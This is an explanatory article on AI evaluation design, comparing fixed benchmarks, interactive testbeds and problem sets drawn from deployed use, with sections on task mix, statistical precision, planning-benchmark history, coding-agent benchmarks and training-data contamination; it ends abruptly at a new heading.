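# Static benchmarks, interactive testbeds and problems from deployed applications in AI evaluation

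## Three ways to test an AI system

AI evaluation means giving an AI system tasks and judging what it does, usually with a numerical score. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a system, and outsiders use them to compare different companies' systems. Every test needs tasks and a scorer, which turns the system's output or behaviour into a score. The scorer can be code, a person or a second AI model. Many of the systems now tested are large language models, which write text in reply to text. Others are agents, in which a language model can also use tools, for instance to search a database or issue a refund. Software called a harness gives the model those tools, runs it on the tasks and records what happens.

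A benchmark is a set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. The most familiar kind is the static benchmark, or fixed problem set, which is a published collection of problems that do not change in response to the system being tested. An interactive testbed is a controllable environment in which a system's earlier actions affect what it encounters next. A deployment-derived problem set consists of test problems built from records of a system in actual use.

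*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a retail task that illustrates the difference. A customer who has received two tablets asks an online shop's assistant to return the more expensive one and refund the money to a credit card. The customer paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The assistant should therefore decline to refund the credit card and offer to refund the gift card instead.

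As a fixed problem, this case is a page of text containing the policy, the order record and the customer's message, followed by a question about where the shop may send the money. Every system gets the same page, and the scorer compares each reply with an answer key.

In an interactive testbed, the assistant starts with only the customer's opening message. It has to find the account and look up the orders while talking with a simulated customer, usually another language model with instructions about what the customer wants. In the dialogue that *LedgerAgent* reproduces, the assistant offers to refund the credit card and the customer agrees at once. The customer now expects money on the card, so the assistant must either break the policy or take back its offer. A fixed page of text can't include this situation, because the assistant's own offer creates it.

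A deployment-derived version would start with the shop's chat logs. Its builders would pick real conversations and keep whatever a new system needs to face the same request. The logs also provide the task mix, which is the share of each kind of problem. If one real chat in fifty concerns a gift card, about one in fifty problems in a random sample will too, whereas an author who invents the problems has to guess that share.

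### Where tasks come from, and whether they answer back

A benchmark can fit more than one of these definitions, because the source of its tasks and whether the system's actions change its later inputs are separate design choices.

τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, has a fixed list of tasks that it runs interactively. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes it, the list holds 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A simulated customer pursues the goal in each, and the assistant passes if the shop's database ends in the one correct state and its replies contain the required information. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, a later version in which the customer too can use tools, call the result a "controlled testbed".

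Builders can also turn a real request into a fixed test. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, took 500 real support chats about a bank's referral programme and cut each one at the customer's last message. The assistant may look up recorded customer data, and then it must answer, ask a clarifying question, hand over to a human or send the customer back to general routing. The test ends there, so an assistant that asks a clarifying question gets no reply. The chats were sampled at random, but only from those the existing bot had failed to handle, so they don't reflect the mix of requests from all customers.

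An interactive test can also use problems from real applications. For the 53 tasks in *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), trained customer-service staff read genuine shop conversations and extracted what each customer wanted. A language model then plays a customer who wants the same thing. Models also generated much of the shop's data, which human experts reviewed, and the developers concede that the data are not entirely authentic.

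| | The customer's side is frozen | The customer answers back |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote the tasks for the test | The gift-card case as a page of text | τ-bench |
| The tasks come from records of use | The 500 referral chats of Stoianov and colleagues | ECom-Bench |

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026), a survey published in September, shows how common these combinations are. It covers 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark for language models between January 2022 and August 2026. Interactive designs made up 9.5% of the papers from the first eight months of 2024 and 28.2% of those from the same months of 2026. The share with fixed collections of questions, tasks or starting states barely changed, from 95.7% to 95.0%. Interaction has mostly been added to fixed collections rather than replacing them, since 1,441 of the 1,615 interactive benchmarks in the 2026 group,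 or about nine in ten, also used one. One of the survey's examples, Asuka-Bench, fixes 50 web-development tasks but lets a coding agent revise its work after feedback from a browser.

A language model assigned the survey's labels. Wang checked a sample of 100 papers and found that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not measure how often the design labels were right. Even if 5% of the labels in each of the two years were wrong, the rise in interaction would still be at least 8.7 percentage points. The counts cover what researchers publish, which may differ from the tests people run.

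The survey gives no separate figure for sets drawn from deployed applications, because its category for human material combines questions that people wrote with recordings of real activity. An earlier review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to such a figure. For that review, 29 experts read 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% of those benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about a third used partly real ones, such as shopping requests from real people on a mock website.

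### What counts as interaction

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for interactive evaluation. The system must operate in a loop with something outside itself, such as a tool, a user or another agent. What it encounters next must depend at least partly on its earlier behaviour, and that dependence must matter to how the system is judged.

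Having several turns of conversation is not enough to meet these conditions. Suppose a tester writes three customer messages in advance and sends them one after another. An assistant that promises the wrong refund after the first message receives the same second message as one that got everything right, so no action in the test has a consequence. Xuan and colleagues also exclude a model's private reasoning, however long, and tool calls that amount to hidden computation. But a very short task can qualify if the result of one tool call changes what the system sees or how the scorer judges it. The frozen referral chats are a borderline case by this standard. The customer's messages are fixed, but the assistant chooses which records to look up, and the scorer checks its answer against what it found.

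The same paper describes any evaluation as a mapping

$$E: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$$

where X is the evidence that the evaluator accepts, Y is the set of possible judgments and E is the procedure that leads from one to the other. For the gift-card case as a page of text, X is the assistant's reply, E is a comparison with the answer key, and Y is "right" or "wrong". In the interactive version X becomes a trajectory, the full record of the system's observations, actions and results during one run.

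A benchmark that records more evidence does not necessarily use it in scoring. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight rules for a refund assistant, including verifying the customer's identity before acting on an order, confirming eligibility before moving money and refunding exactly the authorised amount. If an assistant skips the identity check but happens to refund the right sum to the right person, a scorer that inspects only the final database passes it, while one that applies the rules to the trajectory fails it, even though both have the same evidence available. Xuan and colleagues found the first kind of scoring far more common among the interactive benchmarks they mapped, many of which record the whole trajectory but judge only the outcome.

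They still consider a fixed test cheaper, cleaner and easier to reproduce when a fixed input and a final answer contain the evidence for a claim. Such a test can show whether an assistant knows the refund policy, for example, but not whether it can recover after promising the wrong thing.

### Four properties of a test

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Nobody can observe "mathematical reasoning" directly, so a benchmark measures a proxy, which may reflect something else. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can calculate with awkward numbers. A model can also know the answer but fail to give it in the required format. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review required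 a structured format such as JSON.

One way to check construct validity is to compare scores across tests. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this check to 1955 work by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

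Ecological validity is the degree to which results under test conditions hold in real use. Stoianov and colleagues found that their offline results did not hold with real customers. They had trained one version of their support assistant to follow the reply templates of human operators. In offline comparisons against those templates, it beat their other version in 74.2% of the cases that were not ties. But maximising resemblance to a good operator's reply turned out to be the wrong goal. In a nine-day trial with real customers, the version trained on templates closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the other version closed 84.4%.

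An evaluation is replicable if another group that repeats it obtains the same result within stated error. Faulty tasks can undermine replicability. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench, even after revision, still contains tasks that no system can solve or that lack a single settled answer. Systems also vary from run to run. On ECom-Bench, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 43.87% of attempts on average but completed only four of the 53 tasks (7.55%) in all eight attempts.

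Extensibility is how easily others can add tasks, environments, agents or scorers to a testbed. Extending a fixed list of questions takes only a new question and its answer, but a new refund task for a simulated shop needs an order in the database, instructions for the simulated customer and a correct final state, all consistent with each other.

### Standard error and rank correlation

A pass rate on a finite list of tasks is an estimate of how the system would do on an endless supply of similar ones. The standard error gives the typical size of the miss. If the system passes a share p of n tasks, it is

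$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a system passes 80% of 20 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 20, or about 0.089. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate covers the true rate roughly 95% of the time.

| Tasks | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 62% to 98% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72% to 88% |
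| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |

Halving the standard error of a score takes four times as many tasks. Comparing two systems is harder because both scores are uncertain. If one system passes 80% and another 75%, each on its own sample of 100 tasks, the difference has a standard error of 5.9 points, and the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the gap is probably real. Giving both systems the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, since a hard task tends to lower both scores. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

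The formula treats tasks as independent draws from the population of interest, and it accounts only for random variation in which tasks were drawn. A wrong answer key, or a task mix unlike real use, shifts the score without increasing the standard error.

Rank correlation measures whether two tests put systems in the same order. Spearman's version takes, for each of m systems, the difference d between its places on the two lists:

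$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. If one test ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, four systems have moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Two random orderings of five systems reach 0.8 or more one time in fifteen, so a value this high can arise by chance. The measure also ignores the size of the gaps between systems, so ρ can be 1 even when one test shows a narrow lead and the other a wide one.

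### How the question arose

Concerns about fixed tests predate language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Blocksworld was the standard test in planning, the branch of AI that studies how a program can choose actions to reach a goal. Each problem gives a starting arrangement of blocks and a goal arrangement, and the program must find the moves that lead from one to the other. In the classic version, blocks move only when the program moves them, and every move works as intended.

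In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe, of the University of Massachusetts, complained that AI had no standard practice of evaluation, and that researchers built programs and assumed they would learn something by building them. Cohen and Howe divided a research project into five stages, from choosing a task to analyzing experiments, and listed questions to ask at each stage. For example, a researcher who has narrowed a task should ask whether it still represents the class it came from and whether the narrowing has removed the interesting parts. They also asked when a method can be called general, and admitted that they had no answer.

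Two years later, on 25 June 1990, NASA's Ames Research Center held a one-day workshop on benchmarks for agents. Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991), in *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*, report that the workshop reached no consensus and that they had not expected one. Martha Pollack presented Tileworld, a simulated grid with adjustable difficulty, and asked for benchmarks that are "multi-dimensional and tunable". Rodney Brooks, who built physical robots, pointed out that nobody can test a mobile robot on a standard recorded sequence of inputs. He also distrusted simulations, which he said "are doomed to succeed", a line he credited to others.

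In "Benchmarks Are Not Enough", Cohen and Howe argued that a benchmark standardises a demonstration without explaining it. They added that researchers who aim at a benchmark tend to treat surprising behaviour as a bug and remove it, when it might have led to a new hypothesis. Cohen and David Hart also offered Phoenix, a simulation of forest fires in Yellowstone National Park, to other laboratories so that they could "replicate and/or extend" the work.

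The sharpest disagreement in the notes is about simplification. Pat Langley of NASA Ames agreed that real-world problems have practical importance, but thought they did little to explain why one system outperforms another. For that, he thought researchers needed artificial domains whose features they could vary systematically. David Chapman of Teleos Research replied, in effect, that simplifying a domain removes the structure that makes action possible. He argued that people exploit patterns in real-world variation, while the noise in simulated worlds is usually uniform and useless, so a simplified world can be harder to act in than the real one. In 1993, planning researchers were still debating in print how far results from such worlds generalize.

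## How a fixed problem set misrepresents real problems

A benchmark with a correct answer key and scorer can still give the wrong system the higher score if its problems differ from the ones users bring. It may have too many problems of one kind or leave out another kind entirely, and neither fault is visible in the score. A benchmark can have these faults on the day it is released, whereas contamination (test problems appearing in a model's training data) and saturation (all the best systems scoring near the top) develop as it ages.

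### The score as a weighted average

Suppose the problems in a test fall into K kinds. If $w_k$ is the share of problems that belong to kind k, and $p_k$ is the system's success rate on that kind, the overall score is

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k$$

The success rates depend on the system, but the share of each type of problem in the test depends on whoever put it together, and often on which problems were easy to collect.

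Take two systems. A solves 95% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, while B solves 88% and 60%. On a test with 90% easy problems, A scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30, or 88.5%. Other mixes give other results:

| Share of easy problems | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 85.2% | A, by 3.3 points |
| 70% | 75.5% | 79.6% | B, by 4.1 points |
| 40% | 56.0% | 71.2% | B, by 15.2 points |

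System A scores 7 points higher than system B on easy problems and 30 points lower on hard ones. If w is the share of easy problems, their overall scores are equal when 7w = 30(1 − w), which gives w = 30/37, or about 81%. A user whose own problems are 40% easy should therefore choose B, but would choose A based on a test with 90% easy problems. If B were better on both kinds, it would score higher on any mix, so the ranking can reverse only when each system is better on one kind.

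### When reweighting works

If a benchmark's results include a success rate for each kind of problem, users can recalculate the overall score for their own mix of problems, though they lose some precision. In a test with 90 easy problems and only ten hard ones, B's success rate on the hard problems has a standard error of 15.5 points. The standard error of B's overall score is 3.5 points at the test's own mix and 9.4 points when the score is reweighted to 60% hard problems.

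Reweighting also assumes that the test's problems of each kind resemble the user's problems of that kind. A shared label is weak evidence that they do. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) examines 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks that ask coding agents to change existing software. For each reference solution, it measures how widely the change was spread across the software's folders, how much of it added code rather than removed it, and how central the affected code was. Central code is complex, has many links to other parts of the program, or sits in files that developers have edited often in recent months. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these three measures.

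Three of the five benchmarks are described as tests of building new features. FEA-Bench uses past changes that added components such as functions, and supplies the new functions' names and inputs as hints. FeatBench uses only changes to existing functions. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code per task and requires the agent to restore what the code did. Across the six agent set-ups that Shayanfar and colleagues ran, successes tended to involve changes in fewer places and in code that was less central. A success rate for "new features" on one of these benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would perform for a team whose new features require changes throughout its program.

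No reweighting can repair a test that omits a kind of problem, because nobody has measured the success rate on it. If the missing kind makes up a share m of real requests, the score in real use is

$$S_{\text{real}} = (1-m)\,S_{\text{test}} + m\,p_{\text{missing}}$$

If 20% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test (m = 20%), the real score could lie anywhere in a range 20 points wide. An even smaller share can change a ranking. If system A leads by 3.3 points on the problems in the test, but system B is 30 points better on the missing kind, B overtakes A once the missing kind exceeds about 10% of real requests.

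The choice of weights affects some rankings more than others. *BenchScope* (2026) moderately varied the weights at random in a ranking that combines six language-model benchmarks, and the top model changed 19% of the time. Dropping one benchmark that nearly duplicated another moved the leader to fourth place, and overall the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. The weights mattered less in *StoreBench* (2026), a test in which agents run an online shop. Its score combines business results, reliability and continuity, and the top four models and the last one kept their places under all three weightings tested. Only closely spaced models in the middle swapped. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, although *StoreBench* applies its weights to parts of the score rather than to kinds of problem.

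The user's own shares may also move. People who find that a new assistant can handle harder requests may start sending it harder requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) splits the resulting change in performance into two effects. In the notation above, with $w_A$ for the mix of problems that users send to A and $w_B$ for the mix they send to B, the split is

$$S_B(w_B) - S_A(w_A) = \big[S_B(w_A) - S_A(w_A)\big] + \big[S_B(w_B) - S_B(w_A)\big]$$

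The first bracket compares the systems on the same problems, and the second is the effect of the changed mix. Suppose 70% of the problems users send A are easy, and this share falls to 40% once they have B. B's success rate is 4.1 points higher than A's on the old mix, but the harder mix lowers it by 8.4 points, so B's measured success rate is 4.3 points below A's. A company that compared the two live success rates would keep A, although B is better on both mixes.

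### Eight assumptions about planning benchmarks

In 1998, planning researchers held the first competition between their programs, which they call planners. The organisers defined a common language for writing problems so that many planners could run on the same files. At the 2000 conference, when the second competition took place, all 12 papers on improving classical planning relied heavily on benchmark comparisons.

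In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2002) examined eight assumptions behind benchmark comparisons of planners. They ran 13 versions of seven well-known planners on identical workstations, allowing each up to 30 minutes per problem. They replaced the planners' names with letters to avoid declaring a winner. They reported using 2,057 problems, although their breakdown by source adds up to 1,472. Most came from the two planning competitions, and 72 came from a real application, testing software for a robotic tape library.

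| Assumption | Finding | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of problems does not favour particular general-purpose planners | Eight of nine planners did significantly better on problems their developers had used | No |
| Small changes in how a problem is written do not matter | Reordering a problem's description gave mixed results on 3% to 41% of problems, depending on the planner | No |
| A basic planner can attempt any problem whose label does not demand a set of advanced features | Some labels were wrong, and about half the planners had trouble when problems sorted objects into types | No |
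| The latest version of a planner is the best | Later versions were usually faster, but only one planner in four ended up solving more problems | For speed only |
| Default settings come close to good performance | Earlier studies had found large effects of settings; no new experiment | No |
| The time limit does not distort results | Very few answers arrived after 15 minutes | Yes |
| A weaker computer affects all planners alike | The number solved fell by 7% at most, and no planner's change was significant | Largely, on the two machines tested |
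| The number of steps in a plan separates planners | Planners found plans of equal length for 62% of the problems that more than one of them solved | Partly |

The test of the first assumption is the most relevant to the task mix. Howe and Dahlman asked developers which problems they had used while building their planners. Planner H solved 85% of its development problems and 26% of the others, excluding those on which it ran out of time. Developers may tend to start with easy problems, which could explain some of the gap. Howe and Dahlman also acknowledged that the developers' lists were short and probably incomplete.

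Howe and Dahlman therefore ran a second check that did not depend on the developers' memory. Planning problems come in domains, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and the collection had about 60. They drew 30 domains at random ten times, and each time ranked the 13 planners by how many problems each solved. One planner ranked ahead of the other in all ten draws for only 44 of the 78 pairs (56%). With five domains per draw, the number fell to 21 (27%). Two random draws of 30 from the same 60 or so domains share about half their domains, so rankings would probably be even less stable between two separate collections.

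To test the second assumption, they took 410 problems from the 2000 competition and made ten reshuffled versions of each. They changed only the order in which the files listed the actions and the conditions for each action, which does not affect whether a plan is correct. A planner unaffected by the order would solve either all versions of a problem or none. The least sensitive planner solved only some versions of 14 of the 410 problems, and the two most sensitive did so on 167. Several of the sensitive planners used a method that, in theory, should have been less vulnerable to such changes. A benchmark that states each problem in only one way cannot expose this weakness, and it may rank planners partly by how well its authors' habits happen to suit them.

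Mislabelled problems also caused errors. One planner could not handle conditional effects, where an action's result depends on the situation, but it appeared to solve many problems with them because those problems were labelled as having conditional effects when they had none. Anyone who reweighted the results by label would have credited the planner with an ability it lacked.

Howe and Dahlman did not test whether the whole collection represented the planning problems people care about, and said they were unsure how to. They advised researchers who claim general performance to pick domains at random, and researchers with a specific claim to choose problems that test it and explain their choice. They also wanted the easiest problems removed, and suggested that the field return to testbeds, partly because others can add problems to them.

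### Standard problems that were unusual

Two studies that Howe and Dahlman cite compared well-known benchmark problems with a wider range of problems. The earlier one, published in 1999 by Jean-Paul Watson, Laura Barbulescu, Howe and Darrell Whitley, concerned flowshop scheduling. In a flowshop, every job goes through the same machines in the same order, and the scheduler chooses the order of the jobs so that the whole batch finishes as early as possible. The standard problems drew the time for each job on each machine at random, independently of the others. Times in real factories are more regular, since a large part may take long on every machine, and an old machine may be slow with every part. Results on the standard set did not carry over to problems with more realistic structure. As the structure increased, a state-of-the-art algorithm soon did worse than simpler, faster ones.

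The same group's follow-up, *Contrasting Structured and Random Permutation Flow-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2002), suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less in practice. Most algorithms easily found the best possible schedule for most of the structured problems, and differed little on the rest. The random problems had been harder than the realistic ones, so an algorithm could clearly outperform its rivals on the benchmark but give a factory almost no advantage over using one of them. However, the structured problems were also synthetic, modelled on features of some manufacturing plants rather than taken from a plant's records.

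The other study, by John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux in 2001, found that the best-known benchmark problems in the Blocksworld are atypical, because they need only short plans and the shortest plan is easy to find. The most famous, Sussman's anomaly, has three blocks and takes three moves. It became famous because planners that pursue one goal at a time go wrong on it. Passing it shows that a planner avoids this error, but not that it can find good plans for 50 blocks.

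Slaney and Thiébaux wanted to keep using the Blocksworld. On their project page, *Blocks World*, they argue that researchers need to know why planning problems are hard and which features make some of them manageable, and that artificial domains let them study these questions through mathematical proofs and systematic experiments. They released one program that generates random arrangements of blocks, with every arrangement equally likely, and another that finds the shortest plan for up to about 150 blocks. With these, a researcher can replace a few famous problems with thousands of new ones and compare each plan with the shortest possible.

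Simple problems are also easy to share. For *Structured versus Random Benchmarks for the Permutation Flow-Shop Scheduling Problem*, Watson, Barbulescu and colleagues posted 13,200 structured scheduling problems as plain files, along with the code that generated them. The problems cover 11 settings of a parameter that controls their structure. Another group could rerun the comparison or change one feature at a time without access to a factory. The researchers wanted others to find out when a particular algorithm is likely to do well, and stressed that they were not proposing a new benchmark.

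### Hooker's case against competitive testing

In *Testing Heuristics* (1995), John Hooker, an operations researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that experiments on algorithms had a more basic flaw than the choice of problems. He compared most such experiments to track meets, in which a researcher races a new algorithm against old ones on standard problems and publishes if it wins.

Hooker thought publication would distort a problem set even if everyone behaved honestly. New test problems usually enter the literature in papers about a new algorithm, and such papers rarely appear unless the algorithm did well on them. The accepted set therefore fills up with problems that existing methods can solve, which gives those kinds of problem larger shares in the weighted score. Later algorithms have to succeed on this set to get published, so a method with different strengths looks like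 a failure and goes unpublished. Hooker doubted that anyone could assemble a representative set, or even recognise one, because many real problems are confidential and new ones keep appearing.

A race also doesn't show why one method won, because researchers put every improvement they can think of into their entries and nobody can tell which one made the difference. Unequal effort distorts the comparison too, since a new method may be up against commercial code that has been improved for decades. Hooker cites other researchers' suggestion that interior point methods, a family of algorithms for linear programming, might have seemed too unpromising to pursue if they had arrived a couple of years later, when the older simplex codes had become faster.

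Hooker's alternative is the controlled experiment, and his example is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. Many algorithms for it pick a variable, try "true" and then "false", and repeat the process on what remains. The rule for picking the variable appears to affect their speed a great deal. Hooker and a colleague, V. Vinay, tested two explanations of why some rules work better. One was that good rules lead to subproblems that are likely to have a solution, and the other was that they lead to subproblems that are as simple as possible. Hooker and Vinay built a mathematical model of each explanation, derived predictions from it and ran plain algorithms that were identical except for the rule. The experiments refuted the first explanation and were consistent with the second. By the usual standard the study contributed nothing, because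 its algorithms were slower than published ones.

To learn how problems affect algorithms, Hooker recommends a factorial design. The researcher lists features that might matter, such as size and density, generates a set of problems for each combination of features, and measures average performance on each set. The problems are likely to be unrealistic, but this is deliberate, because it isolates the effect of each feature. Random satisfiability problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value, but practical problems with the same ratio vary enormously in difficulty, apparently because of structures that almost never arise by chance. The experimenter therefore has to build such structures into the generated problems.

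Planning researchers knew few ways to generate parametrized families of hard problems until 2014, when *Parametrized families of hard planning problems from phase transitions* introduced a method. The method generates navigation and scheduling problems near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable, where they are hard. The paper reports significant differences between leading planners on these problems and presents such families as a complement to benchmarks from real applications.

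"Complement" is the right word because a controlled experiment can show how the success rate $p_k$ depends on a problem's features, but not what share $w_k$ of anyone's work each kind of problem makes up. A company choosing between two finished products needs to know both. Hooker accepted benchmarks for comparing finished products but objected to using them as the main research tool.

### Coding benchmarks and what programmers ask for

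Coding agents now provide some of the missing shares, because their makers can record what users request. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (October 2026), Slinko, Golubev and Titov of JetBrains studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers using the company's programming tools used a coding agent in their everyday work. The sessions contain about 14,000 user messages. About half the sessions had a single message, and the researchers analysed the 33% with at least three.

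Gemma 4-31B, an open-weight language model, sorted each message into one of 16 types, such as fixing a bug, planning a change or explaining existing code. If a message contained several requests, the model labelled the main one. Slinko and colleagues applied the same procedure to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent receives a description of a change needed in a software project and edits the code to pass hidden tests.

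| Type of request | SWE-Bench Pro | Long JetBrains sessions |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

In the long sessions, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% were questions about how the project's own code works. Others were requests for the agent to plan, review changes, tidy up code or run commands. Users also switched between types of message, for example asking for a feature, then about existing behaviour, then for a review. Each SWE-Bench Pro task has only one message. Reweighting the benchmark's scores can correct the balance between features and bug fixes, but it can't provide a success rate for code review.

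The labels are uncertain. Three models classified the same 100 sessions, and pairs of them agreed on 76.1% of labels on average. Nobody has checked the accuracy against a set labelled by people. But the gap between the sessions and the benchmark is too large for labelling errors to explain. Even if the classifier had wrongly moved 24% of all messages out of the two main types, features and bug fixes, correcting this would raise their share of session messages to 69%, still 25 points below their share of the benchmark.

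The two columns also count different units. Each benchmark entry is a complete task, while a session message may be a short follow-up, so the shares do not show how the agent's work or its value to users divides between the types. The figures also leave out the shorter sessions, which are the majority. *REAP* (2026) covers some short sessions, building a benchmark from single-message conversations between developers and a coding assistant at a second company. Its mix of tasks also differs from that of benchmarks based on reported issues, where most tasks are bug fixes. Most of its tasks are in Hack, a programming language the company uses heavily, so the set is more realistic for that company than for others.

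Slinko and colleagues found similar variation between groups of users. They applied their classifier to three public collections of coding sessions, and each had a different mix of requests. In one, users mostly told the agent to run things, while another had more planning than the JetBrains sessions. They conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark builders should name the users a benchmark is meant to represent, measure what those users ask for and state when they measured it.

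To show how, they adapted SWE-Bench Pro. They split each task description into three successive messages, which worked for 700 of the 731 public tasks, and added questions about the project's code to 255 of those. They then scored the match with the long sessions by

$$\text{TFAS} = 100\,(S_L\,S_T\,S_R)^{1/3}$$

where the three factors compare the lengths of sessions, the types of request and the order in which types follow one another. Each factor is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, and runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The original tasks score 0, because no one-message task can match a session of three or more. Splitting raised the score to 59.6, and adding questions raised it to 77.8. Planning, code review and several other types are still missing, since it is unclear how to check such work automatically.

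Four models attempted the 700 tasks in each form, three times each. Splitting the description roughly doubled the cost. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, but the changes were about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and no new ranking emerged. This is evidence that the arrangement of messages has little effect on which model looks best at features and bug fixes. It doesn't show whether the missing kinds of request would change the order, because the success rate still counts only the code changes. The agents' answers to the added questions were scored separately, and those scores ranged from 69.8% to 83.0% across the four models.

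Even a test that matched the frequencies of real requests exactly would contain almost none of the rare ones, and some of those can do great damage, such as a command that deletes files. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing such requests separately, with enough tasks to measure performance on them, and reporting the result apart from the main score.

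## How fixed test scores lose meaning over time

SWE-bench Verified, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024), was the standard test of coding agents for about a year and a half. Its problems come from a larger set, SWE-bench, which paired reported issues in 12 open-source Python projects with the fixes that programmers later made. Many of the original problems were unclear or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. As in SWE-Bench Pro, the agent gets a description of the issue and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check its change.

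In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its 500 problems had not changed since launch, but the models being tested and their training data had.

### Test problems in the training data

Language models learn from text and code collected across the web, which can include SWE-bench's public issues and fixes. Filtering out the original files doesn't reliably remove this material from the training data, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out.

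The most direct sign of contamination is a model reproducing benchmark material that wasn't in its prompt. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem over 15 turns. Given a snippet of one problem's description, GPT-5.2 stated the condition that the original fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a fix. Such recall proves exposure but doesn't show how much it raised the score, and a model that fails to recite a fix may still have learned from it.

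Statistical detectors look for subtler traces, usually higher confidence on text the model has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a small model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers, and tested whether ten detectors could tell the two halves apart. One detector averaged 89%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. A short round of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and earns a reward for correct answers, then weakened the signals that most detectors use. The contaminated model still averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, against 40.5% for a clean model with the same later training.

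Evaluators can also compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training data was collected. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, made a similar comparison on SWE-bench Verified and found no detectable relation between a problem's age and how often the top ten agents solved it. This is weak evidence against contamination. SWE-bench came out in 2023 and the leading agents used models from 2025, so the models could have seen old and new problems alike, which would leave no trend.

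Another check is to reword the problems and see whether the score drops. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested this check with 2,048 tasks, each with four possible answers and a right answer that depended on an arbitrary private fact. One copy of each model learned the facts for half the tasks and a second copy learned the rest, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded tasks, so looking for a drop after rewording would have missed nearly all of the effect of exposure. Changing the structure of the tasks more deeply still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The training repeated each record 32 times, so these gains are not estimates for real benchmarks.

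The best evidence from real training data comes from Olmo 3, whose developers publish their data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of the model's later-stage training data and 1% of the rest for semantic duplicates, which are examples that teach the solution to a test problem in different words. They found at least one for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Standard filters, which look mainly for shared strings of text, removed at most 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates.

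Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no such duplicates in the data they searched. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and trained a second copy of each after replacing 500 of the examples with duplicates of half the MuSR problems. They used four duplicates per problem, the rate they estimate for real training data. On the other half of MuSR, which had no duplicates, the contaminated copies scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than the clean ones. For Olmo, one of the three models, part of the gap was due to the clean copy getting worse during training. Holding back half of a benchmark would not have exposed this contamination, since scores also rose on the held-back half.

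### Training for the score

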